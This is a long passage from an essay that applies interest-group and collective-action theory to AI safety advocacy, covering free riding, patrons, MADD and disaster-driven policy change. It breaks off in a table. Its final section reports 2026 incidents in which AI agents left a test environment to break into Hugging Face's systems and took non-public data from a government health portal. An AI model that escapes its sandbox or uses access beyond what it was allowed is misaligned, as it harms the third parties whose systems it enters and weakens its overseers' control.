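A frontier safety law requires the developers of the most capable AI models to test them and report dangers. It faces organised opposition from the start because each developer can estimate what the law would cost. Everyone else benefits, but somebody has to speak for them, which is why Wilson called this kind of politics entrepreneurial. *Assessing the Lay of the Land*, a chapter from a Princeton course text, gives an American parallel. About 80 percent of both Democrats and Republicans favour stronger background checks on buyers at gun shows, but Congress has repeatedly rejected the measure, which the National Rifle Association opposes. The future victims of gun violence can't organise against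 the association because they don't yet know who they are, and the same is true of the future victims of an AI catastrophe.

Such laws can still pass if politicians expect voters to become angry later. The Princeton chapter adds that this depends on whether voters would trace the harm to a politician's decision. A legislator who votes against a safety law may reasonably doubt that anyone will trace the harm to that vote, especially if it might be decades away or never happen.

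A copyright rule affects organised groups on both sides. AI developers want to train their models on books and music without paying, while publishers and record companies want to sell licences. Both sides can afford lawyers, so the likely result is a long negotiation or a lawsuit. A data-centre permit also creates a few winners and a few losers, since the developer and the landowner gain while the neighbours live with the noise. But if the data centre's demand raises electricity prices slightly for a whole region, millions of households pay more and may never connect the increase with the permit.

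A federal ban on state AI laws would benefit companies that would otherwise have to follow many different sets of rules. Its costs would be spread over the people whom those laws might have protected. This is client politics, and the Princeton chapter lists speed and stealth among its usual tactics. Yet in July 2025, the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. The moratorium would have taken power from state governments, and governors and state attorneys general had objected. They were few, organised and well known to senators, so the proposal had concentrated costs as well as those spread across the public.

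Wilson's classification is therefore more useful for a specific policy change than for a whole subject. *Types of Policy and Types of Politics* (Gustavsson, 1980) stresses that Wilson sorted policies by how the change concentrates or disperses costs and benefits. Passing a ban on state laws would be client politics, but repealing it later would be entrepreneurial politics, with the companies defending the ban.

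The Princeton chapter objects that costs and benefits themselves result from politics, since legislators can write a law to spread its costs or concentrate them. It therefore sorts policies by whether supporters and opponents are organised. This classification describes a current dispute more accurately, but it can't explain why some groups organise and others don't, which Olson and Wilson were trying to predict.

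### Why large groups exist anyway

Olson's theory, taken strictly, predicts fewer large groups than there are. The Princeton chapter summarises a 2006 directory that lists 13,776 organised interests in Washington. About 52 percent were corporations, trade associations or professional bodies, as Olson would expect. Public-interest groups made up only 4 percent, but there were more than 500 of them. Their number had grown by 123 percent since 1981, compared with 62 percent for corporations. Foundations and other patrons fund some public-interest groups, which avoids the free-rider problem but does not refute Olson.

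Oliver and Marwell (1988), in *The Paradox of Group Size in Collective Action*, found a more basic problem in the theory. In the worked example above, each citizen's benefit was tiny because the million citizens had to divide $50 million, the same total that the five firms divided. Clean air isn't divided among the people who breathe it. A person with asthma gains just as much when a million other people benefit too, and the lobbyists cost no more. If the benefit to each person and the cost of the campaign stay the same as the group grows, the group's size does not affect whether a member would gain by paying for the campaign.

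A larger group then has an advantage, because it is more likely to include somebody keen enough and rich enough to pay for a whole campaign. If one person in a hundred is, the chance that a group of n people contains at least one is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is about 10 percent for a group of 10, 63 percent for a group of 100, and almost 100 percent for a group of 1,000.

The same reasoning applies when several people have to share the cost. Oliver and Marwell imagined computer users raising $125 for software, with the average user willing to give $5. If everyone is identical, a group of any size needs 25 contributors. If some users are willing to give much more than others, the minimum falls from 15 contributors in a group of 100 to nine in a group of 1,000 and seven in a group of 10,000, because larger groups contain more big givers. Oliver and Marwell call these few contributors the critical mass,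 and they think a large number of free riders does the cause little harm.

They also cite evidence that larger groups act more. In studies of the American riots of the 1960s, the only significant predictor was the size of the Black population, and in studies of disturbances on college campuses, it was the size of the student body. But riots and campus protests are brief, so they are weak evidence about organisations that have to pay staff for years.

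The members of a critical mass also have to find one another. Oliver and Marwell observe that very rich people tend to know each other, and that the residents a new expressway would harm most live near each other. The neighbours of a proposed data centre have the same advantage. People who worry about an AI catastrophe are more scattered, although some know each other from working in AI research.

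### When the first contributions matter most

The worked example also assumed that every dollar was equally effective. Oliver, Marwell and Teixeira (1985), in *A Theory of the Critical Mass. I*, dropped that assumption and wrote a contributor's net gain as

N(r) = V × P(r) − k × r

where r is the amount given, P(r) is the chance of success that it produces, V is the value of success to the contributor, and k is the cost of giving one unit. Their example was a neighbourhood of 1,000 homes that would lose an average of $20,000 each in value if the local school closed. A legal campaign costing $100,000 would certainly save the school.

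Returns decelerate when early contributions achieve the most. If the school board is nervous, the first $10,000 might raise the chance of success to 90 percent, and the next $10,000 only to 92 percent. Every household with more than $11,111 at stake would then gain from contributing to the first $10,000. About 630 households in the example have that much at stake, far more than the campaign needs, so each may wait for another to pay. Somebody usually does, but contributions stop early because a household would need $500,000 at stake to gain from contributing to the second $10,000.

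Returns accelerate when early contributions achieve almost nothing and later ones achieve more. A resident with $30,000 at stake might give $10,000 and raise the chance of success by only 1.56 percentage points. That is worth $468, so the resident loses $9,532. But if the gift leads neighbours to contribute the other $90,000, the school is safe and the resident comes out $20,000 ahead. A promise to refund everybody unless the full amount comes in can have the same effect. When returns accelerate, Oliver and colleagues expect that usually nothing happens, but that occasionally a few determined people start an effort that grows quickly.

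They thought political demonstrations followed this accelerating pattern. *Mapping the Production and Mobilization Functions of Collective Action* reports a survey experiment in which 880 undergraduates assessed a hypothetical student protest. The experiment found decelerating returns on average, with differences between individuals. This is only weak evidence against the accelerating account of protest, because the experiment measured what students believed and intended rather than what they did.

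AI policy probably has both patterns. When few people are working on a technical question, the first experts to draft a bill or testify can make a large difference, as the regular witnesses in May and Koski's study did on critical infrastructure. A public contest with a rich industry is more likely to have accelerating returns. The industry can pay for election campaigns as well as lobbyists, so early contributors to the other side may see no result for years.

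### Moral and social motives

People also contribute for reasons that have little to do with the chance of success. In *Social and Solidary Incentives*, Passy describes Olson's theory as one in which people take part mainly because of personal and instrumental incentives. Oliver's (2004) teaching notes on social movements give a wider list, which she traces to Wilson. Material incentives are payments or penalties. Solidary incentives come from other people and include their respect and the pleasure of doing things together. Purposive incentives are the feeling of having done the right thing.

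In the formula, social and moral rewards add a term s for what a person gets from taking part:

Δp × b + s > c

When contributing costs $2.50, s does not have to be large. This helps explain why many people sign petitions and make small donations, and why fewer give up their jobs for a cause. It also makes the theory harder to test, because anyone can explain a contribution afterwards by supposing s was large enough. Olson thought his theory was not particularly useful for studying religious and philanthropic groups.

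Concern for other people changes the calculation more than enjoyment does. A citizen who cared about everyone's benefit as much as their own would count the full $50 million in the worked example instead of $50. A $2.50 contribution would then have an expected value of $25. Giving would still make sense for someone who valued a dollar for a stranger a little over a tenth as much as a dollar for themselves.

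### Whether extinction is a large enough stake

It is tempting to think that nobody would free ride on their own survival. American regulators value preventing one death at somewhat over $10 million when they assess safety rules, so $10 million is a reasonable figure for what survival is worth to one person. Suppose a frontier safety law would reduce the chance of human extinction by two percentage points. The law is then worth $200,000 to each person. If the campaign for it has the same cost, effect and million possible contributors as before, one person's $2.50 has an expected return of

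0.0000005 × $200,000 = $0.10

The stake is 4,000 times larger than the original $50, and so is the expected return, but a self-interested person still loses 96 cents of every dollar. The contribution reduces that person's chance of dying by one in 100 million, roughly the risk of driving a mile or two on American roads. The return would cover the cost only for someone who thought the law would reduce the chance of extinction by at least 50 percentage points. The law would also protect billions of other people, but their survival adds nothing to b for a self-interested person.

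In a footnote, Olson accepted that a large group might provide itself with a little of a collective good if the benefits were a thousand or a million times the cost, but he thought such cases were trivial in practice. In this example, each dollar returns a total of $40,000 to the million possible contributors, but it would have to return $1 million to make it worthwhile for each member to pay.

AI companies face a similar problem. A company that slows down alone gives up revenue, while the reduction in risk benefits everyone and rivals may continue. But there are few leading developers, and they watch one another closely, which makes them closer to Olson's group of twenty firms than to his latent group. An agreement among them is therefore possible, although competition law and mutual distrust could prevent it.

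A very large stake makes more difference when early contributions are the most effective. If the first $25,000 raised the law's chance of passing by 15 percentage points, that increase would be worth $30,000 to a single self-interested donor with $200,000 at stake, but only $7.50 to one with $50 at stake. The threat of extinction can therefore enlarge the critical mass, even though it gives most people no selfish reason to join.

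The case for contributing is strongest for people who care about strangers. On the same assumptions, each $2.50 has a one in 100 million chance of saving about eight billion people, which averages out at 80 lives. Even a very slight concern for others would justify the contribution. But the figure depends on two guesses that nobody can verify: how much the campaign would help the law to pass, and how much the law would reduce the risk. Anyone who thinks either effect is zero has no reason of this kind to contribute. The people most likely to act both accept such estimates and feel obliged to follow them, which favours a small, highly committed movement over a mass one.

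## How advocacy groups are founded and kept alive

Even a small, highly committed movement needs an office, staff and continuing funds to pay for them. Political scientists and sociologists disagree about what has to come first: a shock that mobilises people, a founder with something to offer them, a patron who pays the early bills, or a supply of sympathetic people with money to spare. Each answer gives a different reason to expect a public to form around catastrophic AI risk. If shocks create groups, a frightening event should be enough to start one, but if patrons create them, a group could open next month with hardly any members.

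### Disturbances

David Truman, an American political scientist, gave the most optimistic account of how groups form in *The Governmental Process* (1951). He argued that when economic or political change upsets the lives of people who have something in common, they talk to one another, notice their shared interest and, if they feel strongly enough, form an association. The new association alarms other people, who organise in response. Walker (1983), in *The Origins and Maintenance of Interest Groups in America*, describes the result as waves of new groups that continue until the system settles, and begin again with the next disturbance.

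Some of the historical evidence fits Truman's account. New American laws on pollution, consumer protection and workplace safety prompted businesses to organise in self-defence. Walker agrees that people form more groups in periods of upheaval such as the 1930s and 1960s.

People with a grievance often wait for somebody else to organise them. Older Americans needed help with medical bills long before they lobbied for Medicare, the public health insurance for people over 65. McCarthy and Zald point out in *Resource Mobilization and Social Movements* (1977) that older people joined groups only once the bill was before Congress and the American Medical Association had claimed that they were not complaining. The AFL-CIO, a federation of trade unions, had set up the lobbying group that recruited them. Medicare became law in 1965, and more than half of the 46 groups for the elderly in Walker's research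 were founded after that year. Many of them therefore resulted from the new policy and could not have caused it.

### What a founder sells

Robert Salisbury argued in 1969 that a group needs a founder, who sets it up much as one would a business. The founder invests time and money in a bundle of benefits and offers it to possible members for a fee. The bundle may include insurance, companionship or simply the satisfaction of expressing a view. The group lasts as long as members think the bundle is worth the fee and the founder gets enough back to carry on. *The Logic of Collective Action* had explained why people need a reason to join, and Salisbury added that the founder supplies it. Researchers were slow to follow him. As late as 1996, *Public Interest Group Entrepreneurship and Theories of Group Mobilization* said that most work on groups virtually ignored their founders.

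The arithmetic is that of a small firm. If n members each pay d, each costs v to serve, and the group has fixed costs of F, its surplus is

n × (d − v) − F

If each member pays $30 in dues and costs $20 to serve, a group with fixed costs of $500,000 breaks even at 50,000 members. At 80,000 members it has $300,000 left over. Salisbury thought leaders could spend this surplus lobbying for causes they chose themselves, since many members had joined for something else. A group may therefore have many members because it sells good insurance, and its size may be little guide to what they want from the government.

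The American Association of Retired Persons and its sister organisation for retired teachers are the best example of groups that grew by offering benefits to members. Walker reports that their combined membership grew from about 750,000 in 1965 to 13 million in 1979, mainly because they offered medical insurance, holidays and discounts. Few other groups worked this way. In Walker's survey, only about 15 percent of the groups open to any citizen offered insurance, and such groups earned about 1 percent of their revenue from insurance commissions and services to individuals. Salisbury could reply that their members were paying for the satisfaction of supporting a cause. That may well be true, but the founder still has to pay staff before enough members have joined to cover their salaries.

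### Who pays at the start

Walker's answer was that somebody outside the group usually pays. In 1980 and 1981, he sent questionnaires to 913 American associations from a Washington directory, all open to members and concerned with national policy. He left out trade unions, individual companies, local groups, and organisations without members, such as public-interest law firms. He received 564 usable replies, or about 62 percent, although he gives the response rate as 64.8 percent.

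About four-fifths of the associations drew their members from a particular occupation or industry. Walker called the rest citizen groups because anybody could join. They ranged from environmental campaigns to associations for blind people.

| Type of group | Had outside money to start | 1980 revenue from dues, publications and conferences | 1980 revenue from gifts and grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupations in the profit-making sector | 34% | 89% | 3% |
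| Occupations in both sectors | 56% | 74% | 19% |
| Occupations in the public and non-profit sector | 60% | 63% | 24% |
| Citizen groups | 89% | 47% | 43% |

A trade association can begin with a few firms that already know one another and pay for their staff's travel. A citizen group has to find strangers across the country, so it needs a fairly large staff before it has members to pay for one. Of the citizen groups founded after 1945, 68 percent received gifts from individuals at the start, 39 percent foundation grants, 23 percent help from other associations, and 10 percent government money. Wealthy individuals were also the patrons most willing to back an untested group on their own, while government agencies mostly waited until a group had a record.

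The 89 percent figure covers only groups that still existed in 1980. Suppose only half of all new citizen groups had found a patron, and 80 percent of those survived, compared with 10 percent of the others. Of every 100 groups, 40 would have survived with a patron and 5 without, so a survey of the survivors would find that 89 percent had started with outside money. Walker's result is therefore compatible with many groups starting unaided and soon folding. Patrons may also pick groups that would have lasted anyway. Walker asked about any financial assistance, so the 89 percent may include some groups that received only small gifts.

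Walker warned that surveying only surviving groups makes citizen groups look newer than they are, because older ones that closed are missing from the record. In *Organized Interests and American Political Development*, Tichenor and Harris studied the Progressive Era of the early twentieth century and found significant changes in how groups took part in national politics, half a century before the boom Walker was explaining.

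Walker repeated the survey in 1985 and drew on both rounds in his book *Mobilizing Interest Groups in America* (1991). According to *Resources and Agendas* (2021), a reassessment of that book, Walker argued that a cause can organise through an existing body of members or through access to patrons, and that its position in society largely determines which route is open to it. No existing membership body treats catastrophic AI risk as its own concern, so that cause is more likely to organise through patrons.

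### Sympathisers with money

The American sociologists McCarthy and Zald questioned whether a movement has to begin with aggrieved people. For some purposes they were willing to assume that every society always has enough discontent to supply a movement, provided the movement is well organised and backed by some established elite. The money and labour available to movements, by contrast, vary.

McCarthy and Zald classified people by whether they believe in a cause, whether they give something to it, and whether they would gain from its success. Conscience constituents give without standing to benefit directly, as white liberals in the North did when they supported the civil rights movement in the South. A "classical" organisation seeks support from the people it hopes to help. A "professional" one has paid staff and raises most of its money from conscience constituents, so it needs few of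 its supporters to do any work. People with the most spare money tend to have the fewest complaints about their own lives, so McCarthy and Zald expected organisations to multiply where well-off sympathisers were plentiful, even if the intended beneficiaries had nothing to give.

Their article proposed hypotheses more than it tested them, and most of its cases were left-wing American organisations. Jenkins (1983), in *Resource mobilization theory and the study of social movements*, put discontent back into the explanation, alongside resources and political opportunity, and argued that whether people mobilise depends mainly on how well organised they already are.

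Donors who fund work to prevent an AI catastrophe do not fit neatly into the categories. They would benefit from preventing it, as everybody would, but each donor's share of the benefit is far too small to repay a donation, as it was for the self-interested citizen in the previous section. In practice, then, they give as conscience constituents do.

### Crowding

A founder who has secured a patron may still find that another group already does the same work. Ecologists explain the number of animals in a habitat by its food and space, and Gray and Lowery applied the same reasoning to lobbying organisations in the fifty American states in *The Population Ecology of Interest Representation*. Similar groups draw on the same donors, members and legislators' time, so each needs a niche that others have not filled. Gray and Lowery concluded that this environment tightly limits the number and kinds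 of groups a state can support, and how much those groups can affect policy.

Using data from the early 1980s, Lowery and Gray found in *The Density of State Interest Group Systems* that the density of interest groups (roughly, the number of groups for a given size of economy) fell as state economies grew. If disturbances produced groups freely, larger and more complex economies should have a higher density of groups.

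The first few groups of a new kind make the next one easier to start, because donors and officials have learned what such a group is. Anthony Nownes found this pattern in 2004 among American gay and lesbian rights organisations, whose founding rate rose with the number of existing groups and later fell as they competed. Hightower (2024), in *The population ecology of interest groups and counter-mobilization*, cites this work and two other studies as showing that new foundings depend on how many similar groups already exist. The number of organisations is therefore a poor measure of public concern, since ten small groups may share one pool of supporters and an eleventh may take its members from them.

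### Mothers Against Drunk Driving

In May 1980, a drunk driver killed 13-year-old Cari Lightner as she walked along a road in Fair Oaks, California. He had earlier convictions for drunk driving and was out on bail after another arrest. Police officers told her mother, Candace Lightner, that he would probably spend little time in prison. Four months later, she founded Mothers Against Drunk Driving (MADD).

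Lightner had no political experience and began with her own savings and insurance money. A private foundation and the federal road-safety agency soon gave grants, and the agency's money helped start chapters. In Maryland, Cindi Lamb, whose baby daughter had been paralysed in a crash with a drunk driver, organised another branch. By the mid-1980s, MADD had more than 300 chapters. Their volunteers supported bereaved families, went to court to monitor how judges sentenced drunk drivers, and lobbied state legislators. A bereaved parent who joined received company and practical help, which Salisbury would have counted as benefits worth paying for.

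Doris Aiken founded Remove Intoxicated Drivers in New York State in 1978, before MADD existed. Her group survived, but it remained much smaller than MADD and relied on local volunteers. Both groups had the same grievance, so the grievance cannot explain why only MADD became a national institution. MADD's central staff, its early grants and Lightner's skill on television are more likely reasons.

California toughened its penalties in 1981. The larger victory came in June 1984, when Congress passed a law that withheld part of a state's federal highway money if people under 21 could buy alcohol there. President Ronald Reagan at first opposed the bill as an intrusion on the states, but he signed it in July. By 1988, every state had complied. In 2000, Congress used the same method to press states to set the blood alcohol limit for drivers at 0.08 percent.

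Annual US deaths in crashes where a driver's blood alcohol was over 0.08 percent fell over the same period, from about 21,000 in 1982 to fewer than 10,000 in 2011. Deaths in all other crashes stayed at roughly 23,000 a year, although Americans drove far more miles. Seat belts, airbags and better roads would have reduced both kinds of death, so something specific to drinking must also have changed.

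It is harder to say how much of the change MADD caused. Americans drank less alcohol per head after the early 1980s, and the population aged, so a smaller share of drivers were in their late teens and twenties. Several states had begun raising their drinking ages in 1976, four years before MADD was founded. Studies that compare states before and after such a change usually find fewer deaths among young drivers. But the economists Jeffrey Miron and Elina Tetelbaum argued in 2009 that any national effect came from states that had acted on their own, and that raising the age did little in states that did so under federal pressure. If they are right, MADD's best-known victory saved fewer lives than its supporters believe. The evidence for MADD's political effect is stronger, because a president reversed his position on a bill it had campaigned for.

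Drunk driving endangered every road user, so the risk was as diffuse as most, but Mothers Against Drunk Driving (MADD) built its constituency from people already harmed. Each year, crashes left thousands of families who knew exactly who was to blame, and organisers could easily find them through reporters and court lists. Families of children hurt by chatbots could organise in the same way, but an advocacy group for catastrophic AI risk has to recruit people who fear the risk without having been harmed by it.

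MADD also outgrew its founder. Lightner left in 1985 after a dispute with the board, and later complained that the group had become "far more neo-prohibitionist than I had ever wanted". Such partings are common enough that sociologists have studied them. *Organizational Issues* (2014), a set of American lecture notes on social movements, summarises Suzanne Staggenborg's research on groups that defended abortion rights. She found that the people who start organisations differ from the professionals who later maintain them. The professionals introduced formal membership lists and voting rules, which helped groups survive bad times, and adopted more conventional tactics.

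### What patronage costs

Walker found that groups tended to keep getting money from the same kinds of sources that had paid for their launch. The correlation between start-up funding and later support was 0.37 for government agencies, 0.43 for foundations and 0.44 for individuals.

Students for a Democratic Society, a radical American student organisation, shows the risk of depending on a patron. It grew from 150 activists in 1962 to more than 20,000 dues-paying members in 1966, but its main income was a series of grants from the United Auto Workers union. When the students became revolutionaries, the union stopped paying, and the group's staff and central office collapsed almost at once. Public exposure of a patron can also damage a group. The National Student Association nearly collapsed in 1967 after the press revealed that the Central Intelligence Agency had funded it for years.

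Patrons may shape a field without giving instructions. In Walker's survey, 46 percent of the groups that received government money wanted the government to do more in society, compared with 21 percent of the groups that did not. Agencies may have chosen groups that already agreed with them, but the effect on public debate is similar either way, because groups with other views have less money. Patrons can also concentrate their funding on a few groups. Jenkins, Carmichael and colleagues found in *Foundation Funding of the Environmental Movement* that the top 20 recipients took over half of all foundation grants to American environmental organisations, and that a third of those 20 had been leading recipients for over five decades.

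The sharpest criticism of outside funding is that it changes what a group asks for. In the early twentieth century, the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP) made lynching and mob violence its main concern. The Garland Fund, a foundation set up in the 1920s, wanted it to work on school segregation. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *The Warping Effects of Philanthropy*, the political scientist Megan Ming Francis found that the fund's money gradually shifted the association's agenda, a process she called "movement capture". The school lawsuits led to the Supreme Court's 1954 ruling against school segregation, one of the civil rights movement's greatest victories, but Francis's objection still applies because it concerns who chose the priority.

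Other writers see the same patrons more favourably. In *Freedom Funders and the Civil Rights Movement*, Dobson (2014) says that a handful of foundations gave modest but useful sums to the movement's leading organisations, and praises the foundations for their courage. The National Committee for Responsive Philanthropy commissioned the paper, which urges today's foundations to learn from that courage.

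### Whether patrons lead or follow

J. Craig Jenkins and Craig Eckert tested both the McCarthy-Zald account and the charge of capture in 1986, using newspaper records of civil rights activity and data on civil rights organisations' funding. *Organizational Issues* reports that they found Black Americans had mobilised before much outside money arrived, so patrons did not start the movement. Funding then went mainly to moderate organisations, especially after the mid-1960s, and it channelled the movement's organisations in a more moderate direction. But some donors knowingly supported militant groups, apparently without trying to moderate them, and the money did not seem to distract the movement from the more radical agenda of Black Power. Funding declined after 1973, once the disruption had died down.

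The sociologist Herbert Haines had looked at the same organisations' income two years earlier. Total funding and funding for the moderates both rose between 1950 and 1970. Haines concluded that militants had made moderates more attractive to donors, which he called a positive radical flank effect. The timing fits, but charitable giving in general was also growing, so some of the increase might have happened without the militants.

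These findings can be reconciled with Walker's because Walker asked whether an organisation had money at its launch, while Jenkins and Eckert asked whether a movement did. Black churches and colleges in the South could supply meeting halls, leaders and collections for a boycott before any national foundation took an interest. Patrons then paid for permanent offices, which outlasted the protests. People worried about an AI catastrophe have no equivalent of the churches, so patrons may have to pay for the earliest stage as well. A group founded that way would be evidence only that its patrons care about the risk.

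### Signing people up and training them

Recruiting members can make a group less dependent on patrons, depending on what the members do. McCarthy and Zald wrote of "paper members", who send money, never meet one another and have no control over the organisation. AcaWiki's *Resource mobilization and social movements* quotes one of their hypotheses, that the more a group relies on isolated contributors, the more its recruitment of the people it claims to help will serve strategic purposes rather than the organisation's work. The group may, for example, have them appear at a press conference without involving them in its planning.

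In *How Organizations Develop Activists* (2014), the American political scientist Hahrie Han compared more and less active local chapters of two national associations, one of environmentalists and one of doctors. The least active chapters relied on "lone wolves", a few volunteers who did most of the work themselves. Others concentrated on mobilising, which means asking as many people as possible for something easy, such as a signature. The most active chapters also mobilised people, but they combined this with organising, which meant giving volunteers real responsibility, putting them in teams and coaching them to recruit and lead others. An organiser who can keep in touch with only about 50 volunteers, for example, can make room for another 200 by training ten of them to look after 20 newcomers each.

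Such comparisons can mislead, because any method is likely to seem effective in a town full of keen people. Han chose chapters in similar communities to reduce the problem, and in 2016 she published three field experiments that addressed it more directly. People who received messages designed to build a relationship with them were more likely to sign petitions, recruit others and attend meetings than people who received ordinary appeals. Kenneth Andrews, Han and colleagues (2010) had earlier surveyed local organisations in the Sierra Club, an American environmental association. They found that having committed activists, and leaders who worked well together, mattered even after allowing for money and favourable surroundings.

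All of this research measures participation or the strength of a group, and having more active members doesn't necessarily change a law. Still, a politician has more reason to fear people who will knock on doors before an election than people who only sign a petition. Training such people takes years of staff time, which probably makes it a poor fit for patrons who make short grants and count new sign-ups.

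## What accidents and disasters do to each kind of policy

Truman expected a disturbance to bring together the people it affected. Thomas Birkland, an American political scientist, has studied more closely what individual disasters do to the policies that deal with them. He calls a disaster or accident a focusing event if it meets five conditions:

1. It is sudden.
2. It is relatively uncommon.
3. It does harm, or reveals that greater harm is possible.
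4. The harm falls, or could fall, on a particular place or on a community of interest, such as people in the same trade.
5. Policymakers and the public learn of it at almost the same time.

Insiders have less control over how an event is described if it is sudden or if the public learns of it when they do. Officials and companies have years to agree on how to describe a slow problem such as soil erosion, but only hours after a tanker hits a reef. If they learn of an accident weeks before anyone else, they can repair the damage and choose how to announce it. Concentrated harm matters because people hurt in the same place can find one another, as the neighbours of a planned expressway can. A near miss can also meet the condition about harm.

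### Four hazards before Congress

In a 1998 article, *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, Birkland compared what witnesses told US congressional committees about earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. He coded whether their testimony favoured changing policy or keeping it as it was, and whether it mentioned a specific event. The percentages below are calculated from his counts.

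| Hazard and years | Who was organised | Pro-change testimony that mentioned an event | Pro-status-quo testimony that mentioned an event | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earthquakes, 1960–1990 | Scientists and engineers | 66% | 38% | +28 |
| Hurricanes, 1960–1990 | No comparable group of experts | 62% | 58% | +4 |
| Oil spills, 1968–1990 | Environmental groups; oil and shipping companies | 46% | 21% | +25 |
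| Nuclear accidents, 1977–1990 | Critics of nuclear power; the nuclear industry | 14% | 19% | −5 |

People who want a new policy have a reason to talk about the latest disaster, while people who like the present policy would usually rather discuss something else. Testimony on earthquakes and oil spills fits this pattern. In testimony on hurricanes, both sides talked about storms at nearly the same rate. In testimony on nuclear power, neither side said much about accidents, and defenders of existing policy mentioned them slightly more often.

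Earthquake and hurricane policy are policies without publics, while oil spill and nuclear power policy both had organised groups on opposing sides. In only one of the two cases of each kind did reformers use events much more than their opponents did. A disaster's effect on a policy therefore depends on who is ready to use the event and what it reveals to other people, as well as on whether the policy has a public.

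### Earthquakes and hurricanes

Californian scientists organised around earthquake risk long before voters took an interest in it. After the San Francisco earthquake of 1906, the city's boosters played down the danger, but seismologists founded a professional society the same year. In his 2005 lecture, Birkland traces how later earthquakes led to laws as this community grew. In 1933, schools in Long Beach collapsed after the pupils had gone home. California soon passed the Field Act to make school buildings safer. In 1971, an earthquake wrecked a new hospital near Los Angeles. Within four years, the state had passed laws on hospital safety and on building near faults, and created a seismic safety commission.

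National policy took longer. The Alaska earthquake of 1964 prompted a large study by the National Academy of Sciences and the first ideas for a federal programme, but Congress did not create one until 1977. By then, events in China had raised hopes that scientists could learn to predict earthquakes. Frank Press, President Jimmy Carter's science adviser, and Senator Alan Cranston of California acted as policy entrepreneurs, people who invest time and reputation in getting a problem or solution taken up. The National Earthquake Hazards Reduction Act gave the experts a permanent programme of research and mitigation, meaning work done before a disaster to reduce the damage.

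Hurricanes had no such community behind them, and they usually led to money for relief. In the testimony that Birkland's lecture compares, witnesses on hurricanes mostly discussed disaster relief, whether or not they mentioned a particular storm. Witnesses on earthquakes also discussed relief when they mentioned a particular earthquake, but otherwise their main subject was the national mitigation programme. The experts therefore helped partly by keeping the subject under discussion between disasters, when nobody else had a reason to raise it.

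Birkland thought Hurricane Andrew, which devastated the area south of Miami in 1992, was the only hurricane with a comparable influence on state policy. It exposed shoddy construction, weak enforcement of building codes, and insurers who could not easily absorb the losses. Florida changed its building rules, set up a catastrophe fund and, from 1999, spent $10 million a year on reducing hurricane losses. The federal government did not adopt a programme on wind hazards until 2004, 27 years after the earthquake programme it was modelled on.

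This comparison can't isolate the effect of having experts. Birkland lists other differences that may have mattered:

- Forecasters can warn people about a hurricane, so residents can prepare and leave. Earthquakes come without warning and inspire more dread.
- California has had several large earthquakes, while the effects of hurricanes are scattered over many places.
- Engineers can do much of the work of protecting buildings from earthquakes. Reducing hurricane damage relies more on restricting where people may build, which is generally unpopular.

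Two earthquake laws that California passed in 1986 do favour the explanation based on expertise. Birkland attributes them to the previous year's Mexico City earthquake, which harmed nobody in California. It is hard to see who except specialists would have pushed for state laws in response to a disaster in another country. A policy without a public can thus benefit from an event that the local public barely notices, provided that experts already have a proposal.

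### The *Exxon Valdez* and Three Mile Island

In March 1989, the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran onto a reef in Prince William Sound, Alaska, and spilled about 11 million gallons of crude oil. Television viewers saw birds and otters coated in oil, and fishing communities lost their income. Congress had argued for more than a decade about liability for oil spills without passing a comprehensive law. In 1990 it passed the Oil Pollution Act, which increased what polluters had to pay and required new tankers to have double hulls.

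People disagreed about the cause, and Birkland's lecture lists three of their explanations: an act of God, a drunk captain and government interference. In Stone's terms, the first is a story of accident and the second is a story of negligence. A jury later acquitted the captain of operating the ship while drunk, but by then the public had someone to blame as well as thousands of visible victims.

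Ten years earlier, part of a reactor core had melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, and more than 100,000 people left the area. But the building around the reactor held in most of the radioactive material, and official studies estimated that the average radiation dose to people nearby was smaller than that from a chest X-ray. Critics disputed the studies. Anyone could recognise a dead otter, but outsiders could judge who was right about the radiation only by trusting one set of experts over another.

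This ambiguity helped both sides of the nuclear debate keep the views they already had. Opponents could cite Three Mile Island as proof that reactors were dangerous, and supporters could reply that the containment had worked. The oil spill, by contrast, gave environmental groups a new advantage. An anti-nuclear movement was also already active before 1979, with arguments about waste, cost and weapons that did not depend on an accident.

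The large difference in Birkland's figures may be partly due to the subjects of the hearings. Committees often discuss nuclear licensing or waste, where witnesses have little reason to mention an accident, but they are more likely to discuss spills just after one. Both sets of figures also depend heavily on a few famous events. Still, the amount of testimony about an accident is a poor guide to its consequences. After Three Mile Island, the American nuclear regulator tightened its rules on operator training and emergency planning, and the industry founded an institute to inspect its own plants.

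### Testimony as a measure

Committee chairs decide which hearings to hold and invite most of the witnesses. If a chair calls a hearing because of a hurricane, the witnesses will talk about that hurricane. Frequent mentions may therefore reflect the chair's interests more than anyone's demands. The percentages also don't show how many witnesses each side had. Classifying the tone of each statement takes judgement, because a seismologist who wants a larger budget for an existing programme could count as a supporter of change or of the status quo.

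Testimony comes mainly from people who are already organised or hold an official position. On the ladder from opinion to electoral effect, it provides evidence about organisation but almost none about salience, because a million frightened people who belong to no group would hardly appear in the record. Congressional hearings also capture little of what happened in California, where experts won many of their most important laws.

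Measures of attention also don't show whether policymakers learned the right lesson. In *Disasters, Catastrophes, and Policy Failure in the Homeland Security Era*, Birkland argues that the emergency services in New York and at the Pentagon performed reasonably well under extreme conditions after the attacks of September 2001, and that failures in areas such as intelligence better explain why nobody stopped the attacks. Congress nevertheless moved the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) into the new Department of Homeland Security, and the government's attention shifted from natural hazards to terrorism.

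The response to Hurricane Katrina broke down four years later, and in 2006 Congress gave back the preparedness work it had taken from FEMA. Birkland accepts that Katrina might have overwhelmed any agency, and he dates FEMA's decline to before the attacks, when the George W. Bush administration cancelled Project Impact, the programme of community grants. But he observes that FEMA was less able than the intelligence agencies to mobilise a constituency against the reorganisation. A burst of attention can damage a policy that has no public, because few people outside government will defend what already works.

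### Two AI incidents in 2026

In the summer of 2026, AI agents at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, broke into computer systems. Agents are AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. In July, agents taking a test of cybersecurity skills left their closed environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. IBTimes UK's *Trump Called AI Safety a 'Hoax'* reports that nearly 700 agents were involved.

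The other incident happened earlier but became public later. On 19 June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending entered a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and retrieved statistics that were not public. According to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026), the data were aggregated, and the Australian government believes the agent did not see personal information.

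| Birkland's condition | Hugging Face | Australian Medicare portal |
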